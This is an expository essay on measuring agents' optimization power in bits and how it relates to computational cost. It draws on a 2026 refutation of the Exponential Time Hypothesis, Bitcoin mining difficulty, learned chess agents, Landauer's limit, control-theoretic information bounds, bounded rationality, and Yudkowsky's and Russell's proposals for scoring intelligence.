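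Computer scientists expected this progress to have a limit. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which holds that, for some constant $c > 0$, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least $2^{cn}$ time. If the hypothesis is true, researchers might keep lowering the base from 1.307, but they cannot bring it arbitrarily close to 1.

OpenAI refuted the hypothesis on October 26, 2026, and Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gave a separate refutation within hours. Lance Fortnow's blog post on the result, Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), gives the new running time for a formula with $n$ variables and $m$ clauses as

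$$(n+m)^{O(1)} \; 2^{O(n \log\log n / \sqrt{\log n})},$$

where $O(\cdot)$ hides constant factors. The second exponent is $n$ times a fraction that shrinks toward zero, so the algorithm eventually beats $2^{cn}$ for any constant $c$, however small. It even counts all the solutions, which is a harder task than finding out whether there is one.

Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, explains how Anthropic's method reduces computation. The method turns the formula into a network of $K$ nodes. Every pair of nodes shares a string of bits, and each node has a table with a number for every combination of the strings that meet there. To count the solutions, the method must multiply the matching table entries for each choice of strings and add up the products. Doing this directly takes about $2^S$ steps, where $S$ is the number of shared bits.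 Instead, the method takes the requirement that both ends of a connection agree and replaces it with a sum of simpler terms, some with a minus sign. Each term takes little computation when evaluated in its own order. The method then merges groups of nodes and repeats the procedure on the merged network.

Each level of this procedure squares the number of nodes and divides the exponent per shared bit by $\sqrt{2}$. Starting from two nodes and ignoring constants, $r$ levels give

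$$K = 2^{2^r}, \qquad \text{exponent per bit} = \left(\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}\right)^r = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\log_2 K}}.$$

This explains both the $\sqrt{\log n}$ in the running time and why the gain arrives so slowly. The exponent falls to a hundredth only when $\log_2 K$ reaches 10,000, at which point $K$ has about 3,000 digits.

Majdoddin calculated how large a formula has to be before the proven bound beats the best earlier methods. For counting solutions when there are as many clauses as variables, the threshold was about $2^{33858}$ clauses, and Majdoddin's improvements lower it to about $2^{420}$. The observable universe has roughly $2^{266}$ atoms. For 3-SAT in general, the improved estimate is $2^{8.6 \times 10^9}$ variables, and OpenAI's algorithm needs even larger formulas. Majdoddin also proves that no algorithm on the same grid design, even with better constants, can gain on general 3-SAT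 below about $2^{6000}$ variables. Both companies' papers state that the algorithms aren't meant for practical use.

A 1,000-variable formula with one solution is still a 1,000-bit target, as it was before October 26. The refutation changed how fast the computation needed to hit such targets has to grow, at least for enormous formulas. So the computation needed for a given number of bits depends on which algorithms people have found so far, and a statement about it can suddenly go out of date. Simpler versions of the refutation followed quickly. *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) reports an 18-page self-contained proof by Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass, posted about a month after the first two.

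The result doesn't speed up hard problems in general. Fortnow points out that it doesn't improve on the best algorithms for Subset Sum (choosing numbers from a list so that they add up to a given total) or the Traveling Salesman problem, which still take roughly $2^{n/2}$ and $2^n$ time. Rewriting these problems as 3-SAT formulas adds so many variables that the saving is lost. Whether P equals NP, meaning whether every problem with quickly checkable solutions also has a quick method for finding them, is still an open question.

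*ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) proposes returning to a weaker assumption that Stearns and Hunt put forward in 1990. The paper proves that this assumption is equivalent to no algorithm solving 3-SAT in $2^{n^{1-\varepsilon}}$ time for any constant $\varepsilon > 0$. The new algorithms are consistent with it, because they divide the exponent $n$ by something close to $\sqrt{\log n}$, which for large $n$ saves less than reducing $n$ to $n^{0.99}$. If the assumption holds, many of the hardness results that depended on the Exponential Time Hypothesis survive with slightly smaller exponents. For example, the Exponential Time Hypothesis ruled out solving a planar version of 3-SAT in $2^{o(\sqrt n)}$ time, where the exponent grows more slowly than $\sqrt n$, and the 1990 assumption still rules out $2^{O(n^{0.49})}$ time.

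### Targets designed to have no shortcut

Some systems depend on targets for which nobody can do better than blind search. Bitcoin uses one to decide who may add the next block of transactions to its public record. Competitors called miners run a block's data through a *hash function*, which turns any input into a 256-bit number that looks random. If the number is above a set threshold, the miner changes a small part of the input and tries again. Halving the threshold adds one bit to the target and doubles the average number of tries. Hash functions are designed so that a number just above the threshold gives no hint about what to try next.

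The network's statistics therefore show how much computation a bit takes. EconoTimes' *Bitcoin Mining Difficulty Rises 7.61% as Weak Fees Pressure Miners* (2026) reports that mining difficulty rose from 134.82 trillion to 145.09 trillion on November 27, 2026. One unit of difficulty stands for about $2^{32}$ tries, so a block now takes around $6.2 \times 10^{23}$ tries on average, which makes it a 79-bit target. The increase added only about a tenth of a bit, but miners had to do 7.61% more work for each block.

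Sorting 24 items happens to take almost exactly as much optimization power as mining a new Bitcoin block, since $24!$ is also about $6.2 \times 10^{23}$. Merge sort needs at most 89 comparisons, so a person can do it with numbered cards in a minute or two. The Turkish news report *Bitcoin ağındaki işlem gücü kritik seviyede* (2026) puts the whole mining network at 1,000 to 1,100 exahashes, or about $10^{21}$ tries, per second. At that rate, a block takes roughly ten minutes.

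Nobody has proved that hashing has no shortcut, so the doubling is a design goal that has held up so far. The mining figures give some evidence that it still holds. If a miner could skip most of the tries, blocks would arrive too quickly, and the network, which adjusts the difficulty about every 2,016 blocks, would keep raising it. The difficulty did rise in late November, but this only partly fits that pattern because it had dropped by 9.1% two weeks earlier. According to the same Turkish report, the network's estimated rate on November 24 was 8% below its level a year before, because a lower Bitcoin price had made older machines unprofitable. A miner with a secret shortcut might use it sparingly to avoid attention, so the figures are evidence against a large shortcut in heavy use but can't rule out one that is rarely used.

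Ryan Williams, a complexity theorist at MIT, asked OpenAI early on whether the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis affected encryption. The company had checked and was reasonably sure that it broke nothing, according to Tamindir's *Yapay Zekanın 27 Yıllık Bilgisayar Bilimi Hipotezini Çürüttüğü İddia Edildi* (2026). Mining looks safe from this algorithm. Someone could write the search for a good hash as a 3-SAT formula, but the formula would need thousands of extra variables for the hash function's intermediate steps, and it would also be far too small for the new algorithm to help.

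### Paying the cost earlier

Optimization that seems to take little computation often relies on a method that took a lot of work to find. The 3-SAT algorithm is an example. Anthropic states that an internal Claude research model found the core of it on October 16, 2026, using 14 million output tokens (short pieces of text) and no human input. Anyone who reads the paper can use the algorithm without repeating that search, just as someone who is told a password doesn't have to guess it.

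Agents that learn shift much of their computation from individual decisions to training. An agent can instead choose by searching, which means listing its options, working out what each would lead to, scoring the results and taking the best. It has to search again for every decision, and more computation usually produces a better choice. A *learned function*, such as a neural network, maps a description of the situation directly to an answer. Most of the computation happens in training, and afterward each answer takes about the same small amount whether the question is easy or hard.

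A search program for a board game can start with little more than the rules, while a learned function needs a vast number of examples and is reliable only in situations its training prepared it for. In practice the distinction is one of degree, and many systems use a learned function to decide where to search.

In 2018 David Silver and colleagues at DeepMind described AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing about 44 million games against itself. Training took nine hours on thousands of specialized chips. During a game, AlphaZero's network selected promising moves and evaluated positions, guiding a search that examined about 60,000 positions per second. Stockfish, one of the strongest conventional programs at the time, examined about 60 million per second, yet AlphaZero won 155 games and lost 6 in a 1,000-game match between them.

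AlphaZero searched a thousandth as many positions as Stockfish, but it evaluated each one with a large neural network on specialized hardware, while Stockfish applied quick hand-written scoring rules on ordinary processors. AlphaZero therefore saved much less than a factor of a thousand in arithmetic or energy, if it saved any at all.

In 2024 Anian Ruoss and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a network to play chess without searching ahead. They took positions from ten million human games and had Stockfish estimate the chance of winning after each legal move, at 50 milliseconds per estimate. This gave them about 15 billion examples. The finished network, which has 270 million parameters, scores each legal move once and plays the one with the highest score. It reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in fast games against people on the website Lichess.

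The network needed little computation during a game because Stockfish had already done the searching. Fifteen billion estimates at 50 milliseconds each add up to about 24 years of engine time, not counting the computation used to train the network. Measuring computation only during play would miss all of this. Chess games quickly reach positions nobody has seen before, and the network played those well too, so it had not just memorized Stockfish's results. It had more trouble finishing games it was winning easily. When many moves all looked certain to win, it could switch from one plan to another, so Ruoss and colleagues let Stockfish choose among the top moves in such positions.

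In 2021, Andy Jones measured how much extra computation in training reduces the computation an agent needs during play. Jones trained many AlphaZero-style agents of different sizes to play Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board. With ten times as much computation in training, an agent could play equally well using about one fifteenth of the computation during play, and this tradeoff continued until the agent did no search at all.

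Whether more training reduces total compute depends on how much the agent will play. Suppose training uses $T$ units of compute and all later play would use $P$. Ten times the training adds $9T$ and saves $\tfrac{14}{15}P$, so it reduces total compute once $P$ is more than about 9.6 times $T$. More training is therefore the better choice for an agent that will play millions of games, but not for one that will play only a few, which should search more instead.

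In later work with language models, search was still worth the extra computation. In 2025 John Schultz and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a language model on board games and then let it search, either with an outside program steering the search or by writing out a tree of possible moves itself. Both kinds of search made the model clearly stronger. In chess it reached grandmaster level while examining a number of positions per move closer to a human grandmaster's than to the millions a conventional engine examines.

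## Does any law tie bits of optimization to a minimum cost?

Methods differ enormously in how much computation they use per bit of optimization, but there could still be a minimum that applies to all of them. Physics, control theory and decision theory each have a law that seems to set one. If any of these minimums were close to what agents actually use, a designer could cap an agent's optimization power by capping its computation.

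### Heat

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing a bit of information must release a minimum amount of heat. Erasing a bit means putting something with two possible states into one chosen state, so that nobody can tell afterward which state it was in before. The minimum is $kT \ln 2$, where $k$ is Boltzmann's constant and $T$ is the temperature above absolute zero. At room temperature this is about $2.9 \times 10^{-21}$ joules.

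Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, get the same figure from a single gas molecule that could be anywhere in a box. Using a piston to confine the molecule to a fraction $p$ of the volume at constant temperature takes $kT \ln(1/p)$ of work, so confining it to one half takes $kT \ln 2$ and fixes one bit. Turning a coin, a door or a train to one of two directions also fixes one bit, but the door takes more work than the coin, and the train more than the door.

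In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky applies the principle to the switch whose position saves or destroys the world. Forcing an unknown switch into the "saved" position erases one bit, so the uncertainty has to move elsewhere, possibly into a single photon of waste heat. The agent benefits because it cares about the switch and not about the photon. Yudkowsky argues that if its preferences covered waste heat as closely as everything else, the second law of thermodynamics would rule out optimization altogether.

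The limit is real, but it is far too low to constrain anything. Hitting Toby's string of identical bits takes roughly ten million bits of optimization, which require a minimum of only about $3 \times 10^{-14}$ joules. A single joule would be enough for $3.5 \times 10^{20}$ bits.

It also doesn't separate efficient methods from wasteful ones. A Bitcoin block is a 79-bit target, so its minimum is about $2.3 \times 10^{-19}$ joules. Miners need around $6.2 \times 10^{23}$ tries to find one. Even if a machine erased just one bit per try, the tries would use about 1,800 joules in total, roughly what a kettle uses in a second. Nearly all of that heat would come from failed tries, and a method that avoided them wouldn't produce it. Computing steps have no fixed minimum energy either. Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that a computer can make every step reversible by keeping extra records, so that it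 has nothing to erase as it goes.

The limit doesn't even apply to optimization power as such. It applies to *entropy*, the uncertainty about a system's state, which is

$$H(X) = -\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x)$$

for a system $X$ whose state is $x$ with probability $p(x)$. A fair coin has 1 bit of entropy. Suppose the agent knows that the world-saving switch is almost certainly in the "destroyed" position, with one chance in a thousand that it isn't. Making sure of "saved" now scores about 10 bits, because that outcome had a probability of only 0.001. But the switch had just 0.011 bits of entropy to begin with. Flipping it is reversible, so the agent needs to get rid of only that small remainder. The heat depends on how much uncertainty the agent removes, while optimization power depends on how unlikely the result was.

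### Observation

A second law concerns what an agent has to know. Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, studied controllers, devices that act on a system to bring it into a desired state. They compared controllers that observe the system first with controllers that act blindly. If $X$ is the system's initial state and $A$ is the action, then the entropy that the controller removes, $\Delta H$, satisfies

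$$\Delta H \le \Delta H_{\text{blind}} + I(X;A).$$

Here $\Delta H_{\text{blind}}$ is the most entropy that any blind controller could remove, and $I(X;A)$ is the *mutual information* between state and action, the number of bits that knowing one gives you about the other. Each bit the controller observes lets it remove at most one bit of entropy beyond the blind limit.

For example, suppose a lamp in another room is equally likely to be on or off, and a controller can either press a button that toggles it or do nothing. If the controller doesn't look, the lamp stays equally likely to be on or off whatever it does. If it looks first, it can press the button only if the lamp is on and so always leave the lamp off, which means one bit of observation removes one bit of entropy. With a sensor that is wrong 11% of the time, the controller gets half a bit of information, and the lamp ends up with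 half a bit of entropy. If the room also has an "off" button, the controller can press that without looking. Touchette and Lloyd note that in their version of this example, information is necessary only because the available actions rearrange states and never merge them.

The proof, which *Proof Explained* goes through step by step, is short. Consider only the occasions on which the controller takes one particular action. On those occasions it does exactly what a blind controller would do if it always took that action, except that the starting distribution is the one left after the observation. So the entropy can't fall by more than $\Delta H_{\text{blind}}$. Averaging over the actions gives

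$$H(X \mid A) - H(Y \mid A) \le \Delta H_{\text{blind}},$$

where $Y$ is the final state and $H(X \mid A)$ is the average entropy of $X$ for someone who knows the action. Knowing the action can't raise the average uncertainty about $Y$, so $H(Y)$ is at least $H(Y \mid A)$. Therefore

$$H(X) - H(Y) \le \Delta H_{\text{blind}} + H(X) - H(X \mid A),$$

and the last two terms are the mutual information.

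In some settings this gives a useful minimum. Sorting 20 items only rearranges them, so a sorter with no information about their order can't remove any entropy, and a successful one needs the full amount, just over 61 bits. Each comparison supplies at most one bit, so any method that relies on comparisons needs at least 62 of them in the worst case. Merge sort needs at most 69. Controlling a chaotic system also requires a minimum amount of information, because small uncertainties keep growing. If the uncertainty about the system's position doubles with every step, a controller has to take in at least one bit per step to stop it from growing. *Passive Entropy Rate Bounds the Information Required for Feedback Control* (2026) derives a related minimum from the rate at which a system produces entropy when it isn't controlled.

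The minimum can also be much lower than the amount of information a controller uses. In a game from *Proof Explained*, a computer picks a five-bit string at random. The output is all zeros if the player enters the same string, and the computer's string otherwise. A player who sees the first four bits and always guesses 1 for the last removes 2.17 bits of entropy. A blind player can remove as much as 1 bit from some starting distribution, so the minimum is only 1.17 bits of information, although the player had 4.

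*Do-Divergence* gives a version for KL divergence. Its baseline is what would have happened if the agent had chosen from the same mix of actions while ignoring its observations. The agent's outcomes can diverge from this baseline by at most the number of bits of information that its actions share with its observations. The paper's example is Maxwell's demon, an imaginary creature that watches gas molecules and opens a small door to let them all collect on one side of a container. Sorting $n$ molecules this way is a divergence of $n$ bits, so the demon needs at least $n$ bits of information about them. However, an agent that always takes the same action scores zero against this baseline, even if it achieves a great deal, because its action doesn't depend on its observations.

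All of these results set a minimum on the information an agent must receive, not on the computation needed to use it. Suppose a thief steals a file containing a hash of the eight-character password from earlier. The hash almost certainly matches only one password, so the thief already has the 48 bits of information that identify it, but may still need around a hundred trillion guesses to find it. Someone who reads the password on a sticky note gets the same 48 bits and can type it in without guessing.

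### How much can one observed bit unlock?

John Wentworth asked whether a similar rule holds for optimization more generally, so that each extra bit an agent observes allows at most one more bit of optimization. He measured optimization by how many bits an onlooker could learn about the agent's goal from the outcome. An agent that can bring about any of 1,024 outcomes, depending on its goal, has 10 bits by this measure. It can also get its favorite outcome, which scores 10 rank bits if all 1,024 are equally likely under the baseline.

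No law ties bits of optimization to a minimum cost. A counterexample is a channel that carries a million-bit message only if the sender also enters a random 50-bit password. A sender who has to guess the password gets through once in $2^{50}$ attempts and conveys about a billionth of a bit per attempt on average. With 50 bits of observation, enough to learn the password, the sender can achieve the full million bits of optimization.

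A single bit of information can also greatly change how much an agent can convey. Suppose an agent may send any 1,000-digit binary number, but a coin toss decides whether only even or only odd numbers get through. An agent that sees the coin can convey 999 bits, while one that doesn't fails half the time and conveys about 500.

However, observing one more fifty-fifty bit can at most double an agent's bits of optimization and add two. An agent that hasn't observed the bit can guess it, and when the guess is right, it steers as well as an agent that looked. On average, the guessing agent therefore achieves at least half as many bits of optimization as the one that looked, minus at most one because the onlooker may not be able to tell whether the guess was right.

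This doesn't contradict Touchette and Lloyd, because entropy doesn't measure how highly an outcome ranks. Suppose there is a blank file behind the password. An agent that unlocks it and writes a million-bit message has replaced one known file with another, so the file's entropy is zero before and after. The message may still be the one the agent ranks highest out of $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$. If the file started with random contents, overwriting them would remove a million bits of entropy, but $\Delta H_{\text{blind}}$ already allows for that. Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, call this term the maximum attainable without observation, and *Proof Explained* stresses that the maximum is over all possible starting distributions, including the one where the password happens to be what the blind controller always types.

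The bound would fail if it compared a sighted controller with a blind one in the *same* situation. *Proof Explained* changes the five-bit game so that a wrong guess replaces the string with a random one (anything except all zeros). Suppose the player knows the string is one of two equally likely possibilities, neither of them all zeros. One observed bit is enough to identify it, and the output then has no entropy. Without that bit, the player can be right at most half the time, which leaves 3.48 bits of entropy, so one bit of observation reduces the final entropy by 3.48 bits.

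One participant in the discussion felt that locks were a kind of cheat, since the world as a whole doesn't respond to short secret formulas. Wentworth replied that a few bits often make a large difference in practice. For example, knowing which catalyst to use in the Haber process, which makes ammonia from nitrogen and hydrogen, lets people produce enormous amounts of fertilizer and explosives. The participant answered that this is knowledge about the laws of nature, and that researchers needed a great many experiments to find it. Somebody also has to build the lock and whatever it protects. An agent with the key can use all of that earlier work, so its own observations and computation are a poor guide to how much it will achieve.

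### Deliberation

The third candidate comes from *bounded rationality*, the study of decisions under limited time, attention and other resources. Ortega and Braun give the example of an antelope that has to choose which way to run from a predator. If it considered every possible path, the predator would probably have eaten it before it chose. They describe such an agent as starting from a baseline distribution $p$, its habits before it deliberates, and then shifting to a better distribution $p_a$. The agent maximizes its expected utility minus a charge for the shift:

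$$F(p_a) = E_{p_a}[u] - \frac{1}{\beta}\,D(p_a \,\|\, p).$$

The second term is a penalty of $1/\beta$ per bit of KL divergence, so a large $\beta$ makes the penalty for deliberation small. Physicists call a quantity of this form *free energy*, and $\beta$ acts as an inverse temperature.

To find the best $p_a$, define a new distribution that multiplies each option's baseline probability by a factor that grows with its utility:

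$$p^*(x) = \frac{p(x)\,2^{\beta u(x)}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_x p(x)\,2^{\beta u(x)}.$$

Substituting this into the definition of KL divergence and rearranging gives

$$F(p_a) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log_2 Z - \frac{1}{\beta}\,D(p_a \,\|\, p^*).$$

The first term doesn't depend on the agent's choice. The divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only when $p_a$ equals $p^*$, so $p^*$ is the best distribution. The formula for $p^*$ resembles *softmax*, a common rule in machine learning for turning scores into probabilities, except that it starts from a baseline.

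With four equally likely options worth 0, 1, 2 and 3, and $\beta = 1$, the best probabilities are 1/15, 2/15, 4/15 and 8/15. The agent's expected utility rises from 1.5 to about 2.27, and its KL divergence is 0.36 bits. At $\beta = 3$ it chooses the best option 87.5% of the time, and that probability approaches 100% as $\beta$ grows without limit. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the agent follows its habits.

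Ortega, Braun and colleagues (2015), in *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, justify the cost with blind search. They require it to depend only on the target's probability, to be higher for rarer targets, and to add up when an agent narrows its options in stages. Narrowing to a half and then to a quarter of that half must have the same cost as narrowing to an eighth at once, so the cost $f$ must satisfy $f(pq) = f(p) + f(q)$. The only continuous solutions are multiples of $\log_2(1/p)$. Since blind search needs $1/p$ draws on average, the cost is proportional to the *logarithm* of the expected number of draws.

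The formula doesn't measure how much computation the agent uses, even when the agent searches blindly. A 40-bit target takes about a million times as many draws as a 20-bit target, but the formula's value for it is only twice as large.

Blind search can also produce the softmax-like choice directly. The agent draws an option from the baseline, accepts it with probability $2^{\beta(u(x) - u_{\max})}$, and otherwise draws again. Here $u_{\max}$ is the highest utility available. In the four-option example, this takes about 2.1 draws on average. Splitting every option into many equivalent ones doesn't change that average. Ortega and colleagues simulated a million options and found that the number of draws grew roughly in proportion to $\beta$, while each increase in $\beta$ brought a smaller gain in utility.

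Ortega and Braun's earlier paper has a version in which the agent draws numbered balls from an urn and keeps the highest number so far. With numbers from one to ten and a penalty of 0.02 per draw, the agent in their example does best to stop after about 35 draws. They prove that, as the number of draws grows, the distribution of the highest result gets very close to a softmax-like distribution in which $\beta$ corresponds to the number of draws.

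The argument for a minimum amount of computation assumes that the agent can't do better than drawing at random. Ortega and colleagues state this assumption and illustrate it with the task of finding the longest straw in a huge disordered pile. The pile has no structure that would let the agent rule out whole groups of straws, so it may as well test them one at a time until one is long enough. But suppose somebody gathers a million straws into a bundle, stands it upright on a table and lowers a flat hand onto it. The first straw to touch the hand is the longest. Choosing that straw is 20 bits of KL divergence from a random choice, whichever method the agent uses, but lowering the hand takes one movement instead of about a million measurements.

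One could try to preserve the link between bits and computation by including the better method in the baseline. Ortega and colleagues allow for this. If an agent already knows the best option, its baseline can contain only that option, and their measure of its computation is then zero. But the baseline no longer describes what would happen without the agent's efforts. For example, someone typing a password they know departs by zero bits from their own habits, which reflects how little they have to compute, and by 48 bits from random typing. Only the 48 bits measure their optimization power.

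The theory doesn't require the agent to calculate the KL term. Ortega and colleagues argue that an agent that weighed the computation its own reasoning requires would face a new and usually harder problem, which would itself require reasoning, and so on without end. Their agent searches until something interrupts it. *An Adversarial Interpretation of Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (2014) explains that the agent will then appear to an outside observer to have been maximizing free energy. The KL term is therefore part of a description of the agent's choices and can be calculated without measuring any computation.

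Ortega and Braun acknowledge the gap between this price and ordinary computational cost. Both *Information, Utility & Bounded Rationality* (2011) and the 2012 paper end by leaving how the price relates to the time and memory that algorithms need for future work. In 2015, Ortega and colleagues still called it their "central assumption" that a single parameter can represent all the different limits on an agent's deliberation.

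Later work has generalized the cost without closing that gap. *Bounded rational decision-making from elementary computations that reduce uncertainty* (2019) builds decisions from small steps that each reduce uncertainty, and treats KL divergence as one important case among possible costs. *Better than logarithmic returns to reasoning* shows how gains can grow logarithmically with the amount of search when an agent looks for good combinations of components. The number of combinations grows exponentially with their size, so if gains grow only in proportion to size, each equal further gain multiplies the search required. This result also depends on the problem, because it assumes that good combinations are about equally common at every size.

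### Minimums and methods

Landauer's limit sets a minimum for heat, and Touchette and Lloyd's bound sets one for observation. Both apply to reductions in entropy and hold for every method. The resource measure in information-theoretic bounded rationality, by contrast, describes how one search method behaves. Using it to estimate computation requires assuming that the agent knows no shortcut, and that assumption is least safe for a very capable agent.

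No law could set a high minimum number of steps for every target of a given size, because for any particular target there is a program that already contains the answer and outputs it. High minimums are possible only for whole families of problems, where the solver doesn't have the answers in advance. Establishing one requires a proof that no algorithm can do better, and such proofs are rare. The Exponential Time Hypothesis would have given 3-SAT a minimum of this kind, but the algorithms that OpenAI and Anthropic released in October 2026 refuted it.

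## Can one number capture both?

Since no general law fixes how much computation a bit of optimization takes, anyone who wants a single score for an agent has to combine the two measurements somehow. In *Optimization*, Yudkowsky proposed dividing one by the other. A senior AI researcher had suggested rating an AI system's intelligence by its memory, processing power and sensory bandwidth. Yudkowsky thought this mistook a cost for an achievement, and quoted the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, who complained that people count lines of code as "lines produced" when they should count them as "lines spent". On Yudkowsky's view intelligence is efficient optimization, where

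$$\text{efficiency} = \frac{\text{optimization power in bits}}{\text{resources used}}.$$

The division is mainly meant to handle evolution. Natural selection makes butterflies, which no engineer can build, but it has had 3.85 billion years and, by Yudkowsky's figure, $10^{44}$ experiments. Counting bits alone might make it look smarter than people, even though human engineers with the same resources would make far better products.

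Dividing bits by steps also removes an oddity of raw bits that a commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* noticed. A robot that solves a puzzle with eight possible states and one solution scores 3 bits. If somebody scrambles the puzzle and the robot solves it again, its total rises to 6 bits even though it is no stronger, while its bits per step stay the same.

The result depends on which resource is the denominator. In a 2012 discussion thread, *Seq Rerun Measuring Optimization Power*, one reader suggested bits per second. The reply was that this would make the score proportional to clock speed, and running a desk calculator a billion times faster would not make it intelligent. Bits per operation avoids that problem but leaves open which operations to count. The chess network that learned from Stockfish's estimates has a very high ratio if only its own play counts, and a much lower one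 if the 24 years of engine time count too. Yudkowsky's second version of the proposal, summarized in *Seq Rerun Efficient Cross-Domain Optimization*, divides by the optimization that went into making the system. This would include the training, but it is much harder to measure than seconds or joules.

### Average and marginal returns

The economist Robin Hanson objected that dividing optimization power by any resource makes little sense. Yudkowsky's reply, *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, concedes much of this with an example. One mind gets 40 bits of optimization from a trillion operations, and another gets 80 bits from two trillion, in the same domain and with the same utility function. Their ratios are identical, but Yudkowsky doesn't think the two minds have to be equally well designed, and he suspects the second is better.

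Blind search shows why that suspicion is reasonable. If each draw takes one operation, a trillion draws yield about 40 bits, so the first mind might only be guessing. Two trillion draws yield about 41 bits, and a blind searcher would need around $1.2 \times 10^{24}$ draws to reach 80, so the second mind must be using a much better method.

Hanson wanted a *production function*, which economists use to describe how output depends on several inputs at once. For a farm the inputs might be land, labor and fertilizer. For a mind they would include processor time, memory and features of its design, and one could ask how much the output rises when a single input increases. With blind search the only input is the number of draws $n$, and the output is roughly

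$$B(n) = \log_2 n \text{ bits}.$$

After a trillion draws, the average is about 40 bits per trillion draws, but further draws are adding bits at a rate of only 1.4 per trillion. Someone deciding whether to buy more computation needs to know the current rate, and the ratio of bits to draws gives only the average.

Yudkowsky answered that a rate of increase is also one quantity divided by another, and then raised a problem that affects both approaches. Division works for *fungible* resources, where any unit can replace any other. Processor cycles are fungible, but most of what a mind produces is not. A second copy of a file adds almost nothing to the value of the first. If someone writes a unique essay by drawing on a thousand unique memories, it's unclear how much they have produced or used up.

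Economists avoid this problem by using market prices, which put a dollar value on nearly everything. But prices depend on the judgment of the people who set them, so a society whose hedge funds are bad at valuing things will have bad prices. Prices also can't help measure how smart a whole economy is, because a more capable economy might value the same inputs quite differently.

Yudkowsky also considered using an AI's own expected utility as the common unit, based on a principle from the AI researcher Steve Omohundro. An AI that divides its computing power well among its tasks can't gain by moving a little from one task to another, so the last unit of computing power must add the same expected utility to each task. This works within an AI already known to be well designed. But an outsider who sees an AI prefer two units of processor time to one unit of memory can't tell whether memory is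 worth more than one unit of processor time or whether the AI uses its processor badly.

In the end Yudkowsky admitted that dividing by total resources was "handwaving" and said that a *partial ordering*, which ranks some pairs of agents but not others, might have to suffice. One agent ranks above another if it gets better results from the same resources. If one needs less time and the other less memory, the ordering may not rank them.

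Even with a single resource, the ranking can change with the budget. At the speed assumed earlier, blind search needs about a second for a 20-bit target but nearly 13 days for a 40-bit one. A method that needs an hour of preparation and then solves either problem immediately is slower for the first target but far faster for the second. A proper comparison requires each method's *cost curve*, the least computation with which it can reach each level of optimization power on a given problem. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post similarly argued that nobody knows what the 40-bit and 80-bit minds would do with each other's resources, and wondered whether a human mind with ten times the memory would work even slightly better or be overwhelmed.

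### Who gets full marks for exhaustive search?

One could avoid this awkward division by ignoring resources and scoring only the results. A reader of *Optimization* objected in 2008 that exhaustive search would then usually be the "best" algorithm. Yudkowsky accepted something close to this for checkers, describing a program that provably plays perfectly from the standard starting position as the "maximally powerful (if not maximally efficient)" optimizer for the game.

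The objection came up again in the 2012 discussion of *How to measure optimisation power*, where a critic saw no point in a measure that gives "a brain-dead algorithm full marks". Armstrong replied, as described earlier, that a system stopped too early scores nothing, but he accepted that exhaustive search has immense power when it has all the time it needs. Its power would drop almost to zero if competent rivals were trying to stop it.

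The critic conceded that this largely answered the objection, but insisted that somebody still has to state the limits, because exhaustive search gets a different score after ten minutes than after ten years. At a million guesses per second, a program has about one chance in 364,000 of finding the eight-character password from earlier in ten minutes. Trying every possibility takes just under seven years, so after ten years the same program has certainly succeeded and scores 48 bits.

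The power of exhaustive search is therefore undefined until someone specifies a machine and a deadline. Armstrong agreed that the definition fails for an algorithm considered in the abstract. The critic still thought the name "optimisation power" was misleading because it suggests a general ability, while the measure applies to one problem at a time.

### Setting the budget first

If power belongs to a whole system, one can fix the machine and the deadline, then compare what different programs achieve. Russell and Subramanian based a definition of rational behavior on this idea in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995). They start from a chess program that searches every line of play to the end. It would eventually choose the right move, but it might take $10^{50}$ times too long and would lose on time under tournament rules. They therefore distinguish *computable* behavior, which some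 program eventually produces, from *feasible* behavior, which some program on the chosen machine produces when it is needed.

An agent is *bounded-optimal* if it runs the best program its machine can run:

$$l_{\text{opt}} = \arg\max_{l \in \mathcal{L}_M} V(l, M, \mathbf{E}).$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_M$ is the set of programs that machine $M$ can run, and $V$ is the expected utility of running program $l$ on $M$ in the environments $\mathbf{E}$. A computer with eight megabytes of program memory can hold any of $2^{67{,}108{,}864}$ programs. At least one of them must have the best expected results in tournament chess, so some program always meets the standard, though nobody knows which one.

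Russell and Subramanian give an example with three decision procedures, which take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and produce answers with expected quality 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. All three have the same ratio of quality to time, 0.1 per second, but which one is best depends on the deadline. With four seconds only the fastest can finish, with six the middle one is best, and with eight the slowest is. Russell and Subramanian also prove that if there is no deadline but each second reduces the answer's value by a fixed amount, the best program is the procedure with the highest quality minus its total time penalty. At 0.05 per second that is the slowest one, which scores 0.35, compared with 0.25 for the middle one and 0.1 for the fastest. This method subtracts computational cost, whereas Yudkowsky divided by it, so it can distinguish between procedures with the same ratio.

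Deadlines can also be unpredictable. An automated mail sorter has to pick a bin for each letter before the next one arrives, or the machine jams. In such cases the best program may run a quick procedure first, so that it has an answer ready, and then use any remaining time to run slower ones.

Strict bounded optimality applies to one exact machine and is hard to establish for complicated programs. Russell and Subramanian therefore define a looser version, which a program meets if some fixed increase in its machine's speed would let it match every rival. In the three-procedure example, a program can work through the best choices for deadlines of 1, 2, 4 and 8 seconds in turn. On a machine four times as fast, its answer is always at least as good as that of the program designed for the actual deadline.

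Bounded optimality scores agents in utility. *Agentic System as Compressor* (Qin and Zhang, 2026) instead gives a score in bits under a fixed budget, by measuring how much help an agentic system needs to reproduce a target. An *agentic system* combines a language model with tools, documents or checking programs. An encoder sees the target and sends a message, from which a decoder must reconstruct the target or something that passes the same test. Both sides already have the task description, the model and the tools, so these don't count toward the message. The message's length in bits is the *agentic codelength*, which shrinks as the decoder can work out more by itself.

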